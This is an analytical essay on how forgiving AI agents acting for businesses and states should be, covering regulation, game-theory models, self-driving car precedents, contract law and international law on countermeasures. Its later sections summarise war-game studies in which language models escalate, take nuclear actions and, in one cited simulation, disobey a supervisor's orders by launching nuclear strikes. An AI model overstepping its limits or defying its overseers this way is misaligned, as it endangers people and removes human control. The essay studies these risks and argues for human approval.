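The deployer shouldn't rely on the model alone to respect these settings, because instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference in Anthropic's employee market. Ordinary payment software can add up the euros forgiven and block any payment that would exceed the cap. A forgiveness rate is harder to enforce this way because it depends on how the model judges excuses.

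Most owners could estimate what falling out with a supplier would cost them, even though few could say what forgiveness rate they want. The deployer can ask for that estimate during set-up, combine it with what the deployer knows about cheating among its customers' suppliers, and propose a rate and a cap in euros. An owner who skips the question keeps the default, and the agent can ask her again after the first shortfall, when she has a reason to care about the answer.

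## Requiring forgiveness by regulation

A café owner who makes her agent strict protects her own money, but the quarrels that follow can hurt the roaster's staff and other customers, whose losses she has little reason to consider. A regulator could therefore require every agent to forgive at some minimum rate that principals cannot lower. Such a rule is worth considering only if forgiveness benefits third parties and principals would choose too little of it on their own.

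### When principals forgive too little

In the earlier market where 30% of agents always defect, about 81% of honest principals choose to forgive if left free to decide, and each honest principal averages 2.3 points a round. A rule that makes all of them forgive doesn't change that average. It raises the constant defectors' average from 1.76 to 1.93, because the agents that never forgave them now do so a third of the time.

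Only the rule's effect on outsiders could therefore justify it. For every 1,000 honest principals, the rule would end retaliation between about 13 pairs of honest parties but add about 19 forgiven defections a round. Outsiders gain when retaliation ends, but they lose from forgiven defections, since a supplier that gets away with short deliveries will probably try them on others. On balance, outsiders gain only if a retaliating pair does them more than one and a half times as much harm per round as a forgiven defection. The rule would end little retaliation in this market because one forgiving party is enough to stop it, and only about 4% of honest pairs have none.

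The argument for requiring forgiveness is stronger where quarrels are expensive for other people. Suppose a quarrel costs the café chain €500 and costs the roaster's staff and other customers €1,000. As before, an honest supplier has one accident in fifty weeks, and a constant cheat takes an extra €120 a week from an agent that forgives a third of shortfalls. If 12% of suppliers cheat, forgiveness costs the chain an average of €5.60 a week per supplier and saves outsiders €17.60. The owner will choose strictness, although everyone except the cheats would together be €12 a week better off per supplier if she forgave. The same conflict arises when between about 8% and 20% of suppliers cheat.

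People outside the deal probably have the most to lose when a large buyer buys from small suppliers. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with human vendors for Walmart. If such an agent dropped a small vendor over one damaged pallet, the vendor might have to lay people off, while the buyer would hardly notice. A rule requiring only very large buyers to forgive such lapses could prevent much of this harm without regulating how a café treats its coffee roaster.

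### Agents that help defectors

Forgiving agents might also benefit outsiders by making people more cooperative in general. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility in a mathematical model of a population of humans and AI agents. The equations appear in a preprint of the same work, *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023).

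Members of the population play single prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate, even with defectors. "Discriminatory" agents recognise what a human intends to do and cooperate only with cooperators. From time to time, a human compares earnings with a randomly chosen role model, who may be a human or an agent, and copies the role model's behaviour with probability

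1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's earnings − own earnings))).

The number β measures how much people weigh earnings when deciding whom to copy. When β is close to zero, they copy almost at random.

The equations imply that, in a very large population, Samaritans bring everyone to cooperate if they make up at least 1 − e^(−β*c*) of it. Discriminatory agents do so if they make up more than *c*/*b*, whatever β is. The table applies these conditions to *c* = 1 and *b* = 2.

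| β | Chance that a defector copies a Samaritan role model | Share of Samaritans needed | Share of discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 63% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 92% | 50% |

Helping defectors works best when earnings have little influence on whom people copy (a low β). Defectors always earn more than Samaritans, but at a low β they often copy Samaritans anyway. Samaritans never change their own behaviour, so they can convert defectors to cooperation but never start defecting themselves. Discriminatory agents instead make cooperation more profitable than defection.

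Booker and colleagues found a similar pattern when players met only their neighbours on a grid or in a network with a few highly connected members. In both settings, Samaritans did little to prevent complete defection at high β. The main results favour discriminatory agents in one respect, because they rest on the assumption that these agents never misjudge anyone. A purchasing agent that has to guess whether a pallet really tore would do worse.

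But a coffee supplier that has just gained €360 from a short delivery has little reason to imitate the buyer that lost it. Businesses that watch their margins are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Zimmaro and colleagues also found that, when people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation increases if those people disregard how well the agents do. Samaritans therefore encourage cooperation more effectively when others ignore their losses.

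In the model, no principal bears that loss. If 10% of the population are Samaritans and β is 1, only about 6.5% of humans end up cooperating. If each Samaritan had a principal, that principal would lose an average of 0.68 per game, while each defector would gain 0.32. A regulator that misjudged β could impose this loss on principals indefinitely while producing very little cooperation.

AI agents may help other people more by refusing bad deals than by offering good ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers could offer half or a tenth of the sum. With 100 humans in each role and β at 0.1, a single AI agent that refused low offers was enough to make humans in both roles fair. At β = 100, it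 took about 58 such agents, and agents that always offered half had no effect, however many there were.

A buyer that pays for 500 kilos and accepts 470 resembles a player who accepts a low offer. A rule that discouraged agents from disputing short deliveries could therefore suppress the kind of refusal that, in this model, spreads fairness better than unconditional generosity does. However, every low offer in the model is deliberate, so refusing one never punishes an innocent party. The model leaves out accidents such as torn pallets, which are the main reason for forgiving.

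### Whether a requirement would invite cheating

The Anh Han, who worked on both models, is also the first author of the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). Han and his colleagues argue that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, exploitation may become normal and destroy the mutual benefits that people expect from AI. They cite experiments on the exploitation of machines and an evolutionary model in which people became less cooperative once they perceived the agents around them as cooperative enough.

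The same review also describes contrary evidence. In repeated games, players who cooperated no matter what could stabilise cooperation even among more selfish people, and in some models a small share of such players is enough. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a reliable cooperator can set an example for people who follow others while being an easy target for people who calculate their own advantage.

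A legal minimum forgiveness rate would make it easier for suppliers to calculate whether cheating pays. A supplier that now needs about twenty trial defections to estimate an agent's forgiveness rate could read the minimum in the statute. It would also know that the minimum applied to every buyer, including those it had never dealt with. This would do no harm if the minimum were below the rate at which cheating pays. If the minimum were above that rate, suppliers would know from the statute that they could profit by cheating any buyer.

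The danger may be smaller when people can't single out the agent. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one computer player contributed to a common pool for ten rounds. Some groups were told that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The group's behavior predicted cooperation, but the label did not. However, players received only anonymous information about the group as a whole, whereas a coffee supplier knows whose agent paid for the missing kilos. Compulsory restraint might therefore be safer in managing shared resources than in dealings between two parties.

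Karpus and colleagues found that people in the United States and Japan treat AI agents differently, so the same minimum might also cost an American principal more than a Japanese one.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Philosophers and lawyers have already debated whether a machine's owner or the state should decide how much the machine sacrifices for others. Their example is a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash and must endanger either its passenger or someone outside. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) summarises the dispute. Jason Millar argues that designers should leave the choice to the user. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want one mandatory setting, because they expect that passengers who could choose would each pick a car that protects its passengers, leaving everyone less safe than if all cars minimised total harm.

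Surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues support this concern. Most participants wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law that would require all cars to minimise deaths.

Contissa and colleagues propose a compromise in which the passenger could turn a knob between an altruistic and an egoistic setting, within legal limits. Suppose the passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's 0.05. Staying on course will certainly kill the pedestrian, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger. The weighted harm is 0.05 for staying and 0.095 for swerving, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal, and would let each legal system decide how much selfishness to accept. A manufacturer whose knob allowed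 an illegal setting would share the liability, and passengers who chose a selfish setting should at least pay higher insurance premiums.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) also defends a mixture of mandatory and personal settings, while *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for having neither.

A forgiveness setting with a compulsory minimum would work much like the knob with a legal limit. But a supplier can make money by deliberately delivering less than it owes, whereas a rule that protects pedestrians in unavoidable crashes won't encourage more crashes, because nobody can make a living by arranging them. The pedestrian is also usually an innocent bystander, while forgiveness mainly spares a party that may have done wrong.

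Crosswalks are a closer parallel, because people can exploit a car's caution there every day. In 2018, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball published a model of pedestrians and cars as players in a game of chicken, in which the player who gives way loses a little and both lose badly if neither does. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. But they can step out in front of a self-driving car without fear, as long as it has room to brake. If pedestrians stop a car 20 times for 15 seconds each, its passenger arrives five minutes late.

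This kind of exploitation benefits outsiders such as pedestrians, who save time. UC Santa Cruz reported that Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars may encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. He also warns that the delays may discourage people from adopting the cars. A city might reasonably accept that tradeoff because it wants people to be able to cross the street, but it has no similar reason to want suppliers to deliver 470 kilos and charge for 500.

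Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human drivers are also more likely to deny the right of way at junctions to autonomous vehicles than to other human drivers. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) suggests that some accidents may have happened because a driver expected the self-driving car to give way, while the car's software relied on the usual compromises between drivers. This is only a conjecture, but the philosopher Ophelia Deroy points to a problem that doesn't depend on it. If nobody lets self-driving cars join the traffic, they will form jams at the side of the road and won't make transport any easier.

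Her colleague Jurgis Karpus asks whether a polite car should then become more aggressive to be useful. A law requiring politeness in every situation would rule this out. The law could instead require cars to stop for people in the road but let them take their right of way at a junction when it is safe. This would protect pedestrians and still let cars respond to pushy drivers. The equivalent for purchasing agents would be a ban on retaliation that seriously harms others, with no duty to pay for missing coffee.

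### Restraint that the law already requires

Germany has already made part of a self-driving car's settings mandatory. Its 2021 act requires the car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) credits Germany with taking the worldwide lead, but also refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The act concerns physical danger, so it offers little guidance on commercial retaliation.

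Contract law comes closer, and it applies whether or not the buyer uses an agent:

- Under section 2-612 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that receives goods in instalments generally can't cancel the whole contract unless the faults substantially reduce the value of the whole.
- Under section 323 of the German Civil Code, a buyer must usually give the seller a reasonable extra period to perform before withdrawing from the contract.
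- In England, courts expect the parties to exchange information before one sues the other, and can make a party that refuses pay more of the costs.

These rules delay or limit the most damaging responses, such as cancelling a contract or starting a lawsuit. They don't set a forgiveness rate or oblige a buyer to give up the €360. They therefore protect an honest roaster from ruin over one torn pallet without rewarding a dishonest one for making up the damage.

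### Writing a rule and checking it

A regulator could go further and set a minimum or maximum level of forgiveness, or require agents to ask for an explanation before they retaliate.

| Rule | Possible wording | How an inspector could check it | How a principal could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The agent must cooperate after at least 30% of apparent defections | Run the agent many times on the same test history | Pay in full, then quietly order less |
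| Maximum | The agent may overlook at most two unexplained shortfalls per supplier a year | Compare recorded weights with payments | Amend the contract to 470 kilos, so that nothing is missing |
| Duty to ask | Before it suspends or cancels a contract, the agent must state the problem and allow two working days for a reply | Read the time-stamped messages | Send a standard question and ignore the answer |

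No single minimum rate of forgiveness suits every contract, because cheating becomes profitable at a lower rate in short dealings. With the payoffs used earlier, a minimum of 30% would be safe in the longest relationships but would make cheating profitable in those that last ten rounds or fewer on average. The regulator could set a lower minimum for short contracts, but buyers would then sign short contracts and renew them.

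Testing is relatively easy, since an inspector needs about 120 runs to distinguish an agent that forgives 20% of the time from one that forgives 30%. But an agent could meet the minimum by forgiving €5 shortfalls and retaliating over every €360 shortfall, so the rule would have to consider the value of the shortfalls forgiven as well as their number. The owner could also get around the rule by leaving the agent unchanged and cancelling the order herself. A national minimum would not stop foreign agents from retaliating unless a treaty bound them too.

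A maximum on forgiveness protects the cheat's next victims. It is also easier to justify to a principal who never chose a patient agent. But it would stop an owner from being generous with her own money to a roaster she has known for ten years, and it would sometimes deny forgiveness to an honest supplier for a third accident. A regulator would need good evidence that forgiven suppliers go on to cheat others. Cheats could also get around the limit by trading under several names.

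A duty to ask for an explanation still lets an agent refuse to forgive once it has the answer. Asking takes one message, and in the scheduling experiment by Chugh and colleagues, a single request for verification was enough to defeat a lie. If the agent may hold back the disputed €360 while it waits, a cheat gains nothing from the delay. The cost to principals then hardly depends on how many suppliers cheat, whereas the cost of a required minimum of forgiveness rises with each one that does.

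The other side could still stall by answering each question with a new excuse, so the duty should end after one question and a fixed deadline. It also needs an exception for emergencies, such as when a suspected fraudulent payment is about to leave the account.

An inspector can use logs to confirm that the agent asked, but not that the answer affected its decision. To test that, the inspector can give the agent the same shortfall repeatedly, with and without a carrier's damage report in the reply. If the agent cancels the contract equally often in both cases, the report isn't affecting its decision.

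A duty to ask is therefore the best starting point. It protects honest counterparties from hasty retaliation, which is where the case for protecting outsiders is strongest, and the regulator can impose it without knowing the payoffs in every market.

### Who should compensate principals

A compulsory minimum level of forgiveness takes money from principals to benefit other people. In the example where forgiveness loses the café chain €5.60 a week per supplier, a chain with eight suppliers would lose €2,240 over fifty weeks, and its owner may fairly ask why she should pay for other people's benefit.

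Users should sometimes bear the losses that result when regulation requires their AI agents to be forgiving. Car passengers get no compensation for waiting at crosswalks, and few would think they deserve it, because the delays are short and most passengers also cross streets on foot. Requiring an agent to ask a supplier for an explanation before dropping it is similar. The burden is small, and most firms sell as well as buy, so they would want their own customers' agents to ask first.

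A minimum that costs €2,240 a year is harder to defend in this way, especially if the owner rarely benefits from anyone else's restraint. Without compensation, she may look for ways around the rule or stop using an agent. Contissa and colleagues raise the same concern about cars, which many people may refuse to use if the law imposes an impartial setting.

The regulator could charge a levy to the side that benefits. If suppliers paid 0.1% of each €6,000 invoice, the regulator would collect €6 and could pay the buyer a flat €5.60 a week for each supplier. The buyer would receive the same amount whether or not a supplier cheated, so she would still have a reason to avoid cheats. But suppliers would probably recover part of the levy through higher prices. The flat payment would also do little for an unlucky buyer. A chain that dealt all year with a supplier that always cheated would lose an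 extra €6,000 and receive €280 for that supplier.

A shared fund could instead repay actual losses, which would help the unlucky chain far more. It would have to work out how much of each loss the rule caused, because an owner who would have forgiven anyway loses nothing from the rule. If the fund relied on the forgiveness rate each owner had requested, every owner would request zero and claim the whole loss. Like private insurance, the fund would also give owners less reason to check deliveries. It should leave part of each loss with the owner and take over her claim against the supplier, so that a supplier who cheated pays whenever it can be found.

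| | No compensation | Levy with flat payments | Shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the ordinary cost | Principals | Suppliers, and buyers through prices | Whoever pays into the fund |
| Help for a chain that loses €6,000 | None | €280 | Most of the loss |
| Owner's reason to avoid cheats | Strong | Strong | Weaker |
| Main way to abuse it | Evade the rule | Split one supplier into several to collect more payments | Claim for losses the rule didn't cause |

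When the required minimum of forgiveness has a noticeable cost, flat payments are the better basis for compensation, with a fund for the few losses large enough to threaten a business. Compensation also gives the regulator a reason to be careful, because if principals bear the whole cost, it can set the minimum too high without affecting its own budget. If the regulator has to pay every supplier €5.60 a week, it has to show that outsiders gain at least that much.

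## Deciding on restraint for agents that act for states

When a rule requires a café chain's agent to be forgiving, a government can compensate the chain for the resulting losses. When the government's own agent is too patient with another state, the citizens bear the loss, and they can't cancel the service or sell their shares. Money can't replace the territory or lives they may lose. Insurers commonly exclude war from their policies, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

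A state faces few serious crises and may not recover from the first one it mishandles, so an average is as poor a guide here as it is for a loss that would bankrupt the cafés.

Citizens can consent only indirectly, through elections and legislatures, and secrecy makes even this difficult. The cafés' deployer could tell its customers how much the agent would overlook and keep the figures from their suppliers. A government can't tell fifty million people when its agent will retaliate without also telling its adversaries. It can publish rules that are safe for everyone to know, such as requiring a person to approve any strike abroad, and show the exact thresholds to a legislative committee. This is weaker consent than the café owner's, because the committee can't tell voters what it approved. Foreigners whom a mistaken strike would harm have no vote.

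### A power cut that may be an attack

Suppose an agent defends a country's electricity grid, and a server in a neighbouring state starts sending commands that switch off substations. The neighbour may be attacking, but the server belongs to a maintenance company that has just sent out an update, which may be faulty. The agent can break into the server and disable it immediately, or it can wait thirty minutes while officials call the company and the neighbouring government.

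| | The neighbour is attacking | The update is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | More citizens lose power, including patients on ventilators at home; the neighbour may try the same thing elsewhere | The power stays off somewhat longer, but nobody abroad suffers |
| The agent disables the server | The attack may stop, or resume from another server | The company's other customers suffer, perhaps including a foreign hospital; people in both countries suffer if the neighbour hits back |

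A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will retaliate too readily, because an agent that retaliates by mistake harms foreigners first, while one that waits by mistake mainly harms the citizens of the state it acts for.

How sure the agent should be before it retaliates depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose waiting during a real attack leads to two deaths on average, and mistaken retaliation has a 1% chance of starting a conflict that kills 10,000 people, or 100 deaths on average. The agent should then retaliate only if it is more than 98% sure of an attack (100/102). If the chance of a conflict is instead one in 10,000, mistaken retaliation leads to one death on average and the threshold falls to 33%. These figures are invented, and both thresholds would be higher without the assumption that retaliation stops every real attack and never makes one worse. Nobody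 can measure the chance of starting a war to within a factor of a hundred, so choosing the threshold is largely a political judgment.

An attacker that knows about the thirty-minute wait can plan an attack that takes twenty-five, and can send its commands through a maintenance company so that they look like a bad update. The agent can limit the loss by immediately blocking the server's commands and handing the substations over to local staff, much as the cafés can hold back €360 without accusing anyone. It only has to delay the break-in, so a mistake causes some inconvenience at home but no harm abroad. The hard cases are those in which blocking fails, for instance because the attacker's software is already inside the grid, and every minute of waiting adds to the loss. A surrogate goal wouldn't help, because the neighbour hasn't threatened anything.

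### Self-defence and countermeasures

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council. Many states accept that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if it kills people or causes destruction on a similar scale to a conventional attack, though a brief power cut probably doesn't qualify.

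Below that level, a state can use countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach an obligation to another state but are lawful as a response to that state's own breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which are not a treaty but carry great weight with courts:

- The state may act only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to make it meet its obligations, not to punish it.
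- The response must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force.
- The state must first call on the other side to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
- It must stop once the other side has complied.

According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the grid agent mistakes a private company's faulty update for an attack by the neighbour, its own state may have broken the law. The state could plead necessity without knowing who is responsible, but the break-in would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and it could not seriously impair an essential interest of the neighbour. Even then, the state might still owe compensation.

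A government could hardly escape responsibility by blaming the software either. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and the government body that runs the AI agent is such an organ. This could matter in practice, because *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

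These rules allow a state to respond but don't oblige it to, so a private supplier can build an agent that always waits an hour without putting its customer in breach of them. The state may have other duties, such as protecting life on its territory or helping an ally, and a supplier's design choice wouldn't excuse it from those. Waiting doesn't by itself forfeit the state's claim, but under Article 45 the state can lose the claim by waiving it or by acquiescing in its lapse, so the government should protest even when its agent holds back. If the agent instead retaliated automatically, without first calling on the other side to comply, the state's response would often be unlawful.

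### Crises played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a single language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, in three scenarios, one of which began with one country's cyberattack on another.

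All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In the cyberattack scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. GPT-3.5 averaged one per simulation in that scenario and 1.2 in a neutral scenario with no attack. Its violence therefore had little to do with being attacked, although the averages cover all eight countries and could hide a stronger reaction by the victim. The study is better evidence of how aggressive those early models were than of how they responded to an apparent defection.

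In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 one-on-one crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move learned that this was an accident.

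| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and practised it, and it lost to aggressive opponents, which learned that they could safely escalate. The same restraint kept the peace when GPT-5.2 played against itself in one such scenario. The game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, though one side slowly lost territory. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. A government that tested this model only in open-ended crises would greatly underestimate how far it escalates under a deadline.

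None of the three models was forgiving in any strong sense. They never chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, and their mildest action, a return to the starting positions, made up 6.9% of their choices. GPT-5.2 came closest, but it also tended to underestimate what its opponents would do next, so its restraint may have come from failing to predict attacks rather than forgiving them. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, but that figure appears to combine accidents with deliberate moves, and a side that de-escalates after a nuclear threat may be giving in. A better measure would be how often a model de-escalated right after an opponent's accident, and Payne has published the results needed to calculate this.

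The game's rules also limit what it can show about restraint. Whichever side escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. The rules therefore make a patient player lose to an aggressive one, and they don't penalize the winner for civilian deaths. The instructions also gave the leaders Cold War personalities, one of them cunning and unpredictable. GPT-5.2 lost only four games in a row, which a model with an even chance in each game would do one time in sixteen. Payne's games show how an opponent can learn to exploit restraint, but not how often real states would do so or whether their citizens would be better off with a harsher agent.

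A later study is much larger but has no opponent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

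Each answer was separate from the others, so the study can't measure forgiveness or exploitation. It does show that a single test run is nearly useless to a government buying an agent, and that one model can be more restrained for one customer than for another. Prompt wording also affects restraint. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion, and much less after prompts that emphasised norms. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A supplier therefore can't set an agent's restraint through training alone, because whoever writes the prompts can change it.

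### Supplier or government

The supplier knows more than its customer about how the model behaves, but citizens didn't elect it, and it may sell the same model to both sides of a dispute. It is entitled to refuse the work. Rivera and colleagues noted in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models. A supplier may also decline to build an agent that strikes abroad without human approval. In both cases, the government knows what it isn't getting and can look elsewhere. If the supplier instead sells a defensive agent without disclosing how long the agent will wait before acting, the government can't prepare for the delay, and an adversary may discover it first.

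The government should decide how restrained its agent is, because it answers to the people who will bear the losses from a mistake. For the power grid, it could let the agent block commands on domestic networks without approval, but require a named official to approve any action on a foreign network. Ordinary access controls should enforce that requirement, since a model's restraint can disappear under a deadline. The supplier should report how the agent behaved in repeated tests, with and without time pressure, and in the languages the government will use.

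This leaves the foreign hospital with little protection, because the government that sets the threshold isn't accountable to the hospital's patients. A domestic requirement wouldn't restrain the neighbour's agents either. Only an agreement between the states can deal with both problems.

### Agreements on incidents

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, explores an "international autonomous incidents agreement". The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. States could also share information about where they deploy such systems and open a hotline for incidents. One aim is to reduce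 doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could adopt a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only after someone fires at them. They argue that this could be stable if every state did it. But the rule is close to tit for tat and has the same weakness, which is that one accidental shot could start an exchange between two machines both following it. A safer version would let a system defend itself against the immediate attack but require a person's approval for anything further, so that someone has time to use the hotline.

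The main objection is that states that break such an agreement can exploit those that keep it. CNAS acknowledges that a country that gives up military capabilities because it trusts others to follow a code of conduct is exposed if they cheat. Democracies may be more exposed because they are often more likely to comply with what they sign. Restraint has also collapsed before. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and risk attack to follow the old rules on attacking ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

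This objection is more serious the more a cheat can gain before the other side notices. If a state breaks the rules by sinking a drone boat, its rival loses one boat, probably knows who did it, and can abandon its own restraint the next day. If the first violation disables a national grid or the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack, abandoning restraint the next day may be too late. States can therefore accept shoot-second rules much more safely for drones at sea than for systems whose loss would be decisive.

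Agreements about drones are also easier to verify. Other states can't inspect a drone's code, but as Horowitz and Scharre point out, they can watch what it does. A cyber agent's conduct is much harder to observe, and CNAS doubts that the United States, China and Russia have clearly shared interests in cyberspace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if today's models were deployed in military applications, because nobody can verify that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically. This objection is strong against a promise about how an agent will decide, but weaker against a rule about where a drone may sail.

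Even an imperfect agreement can help a state that has been cheated. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when there are no rules for a state to cite when it retaliates or publicly assigns blame. Such agreements have a mixed record. Air and naval incidents between the United States and China continued after agreements in 1998 and 2014. But when Indian and Chinese troops clashed in 2020, both sides generally avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths.

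States have since agreed on broader principles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and a declaration on responsible military AI that sixty countries have endorsed. The paper still describes the incidents agreement as a possibility. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. At the end of one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before.

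Two neighbouring states could start with a narrower promise about the electricity grid. Each would keep an office open day and night that must answer within thirty minutes when the other asks about hostile traffic from its territory, and help stop it. Agreeing to this would require almost no sacrifice from an honest state. A state that lies or fails to answer may gain half an hour once, but the other side's agent would already be blocking the hostile commands, and the state can expect much less patience next time.
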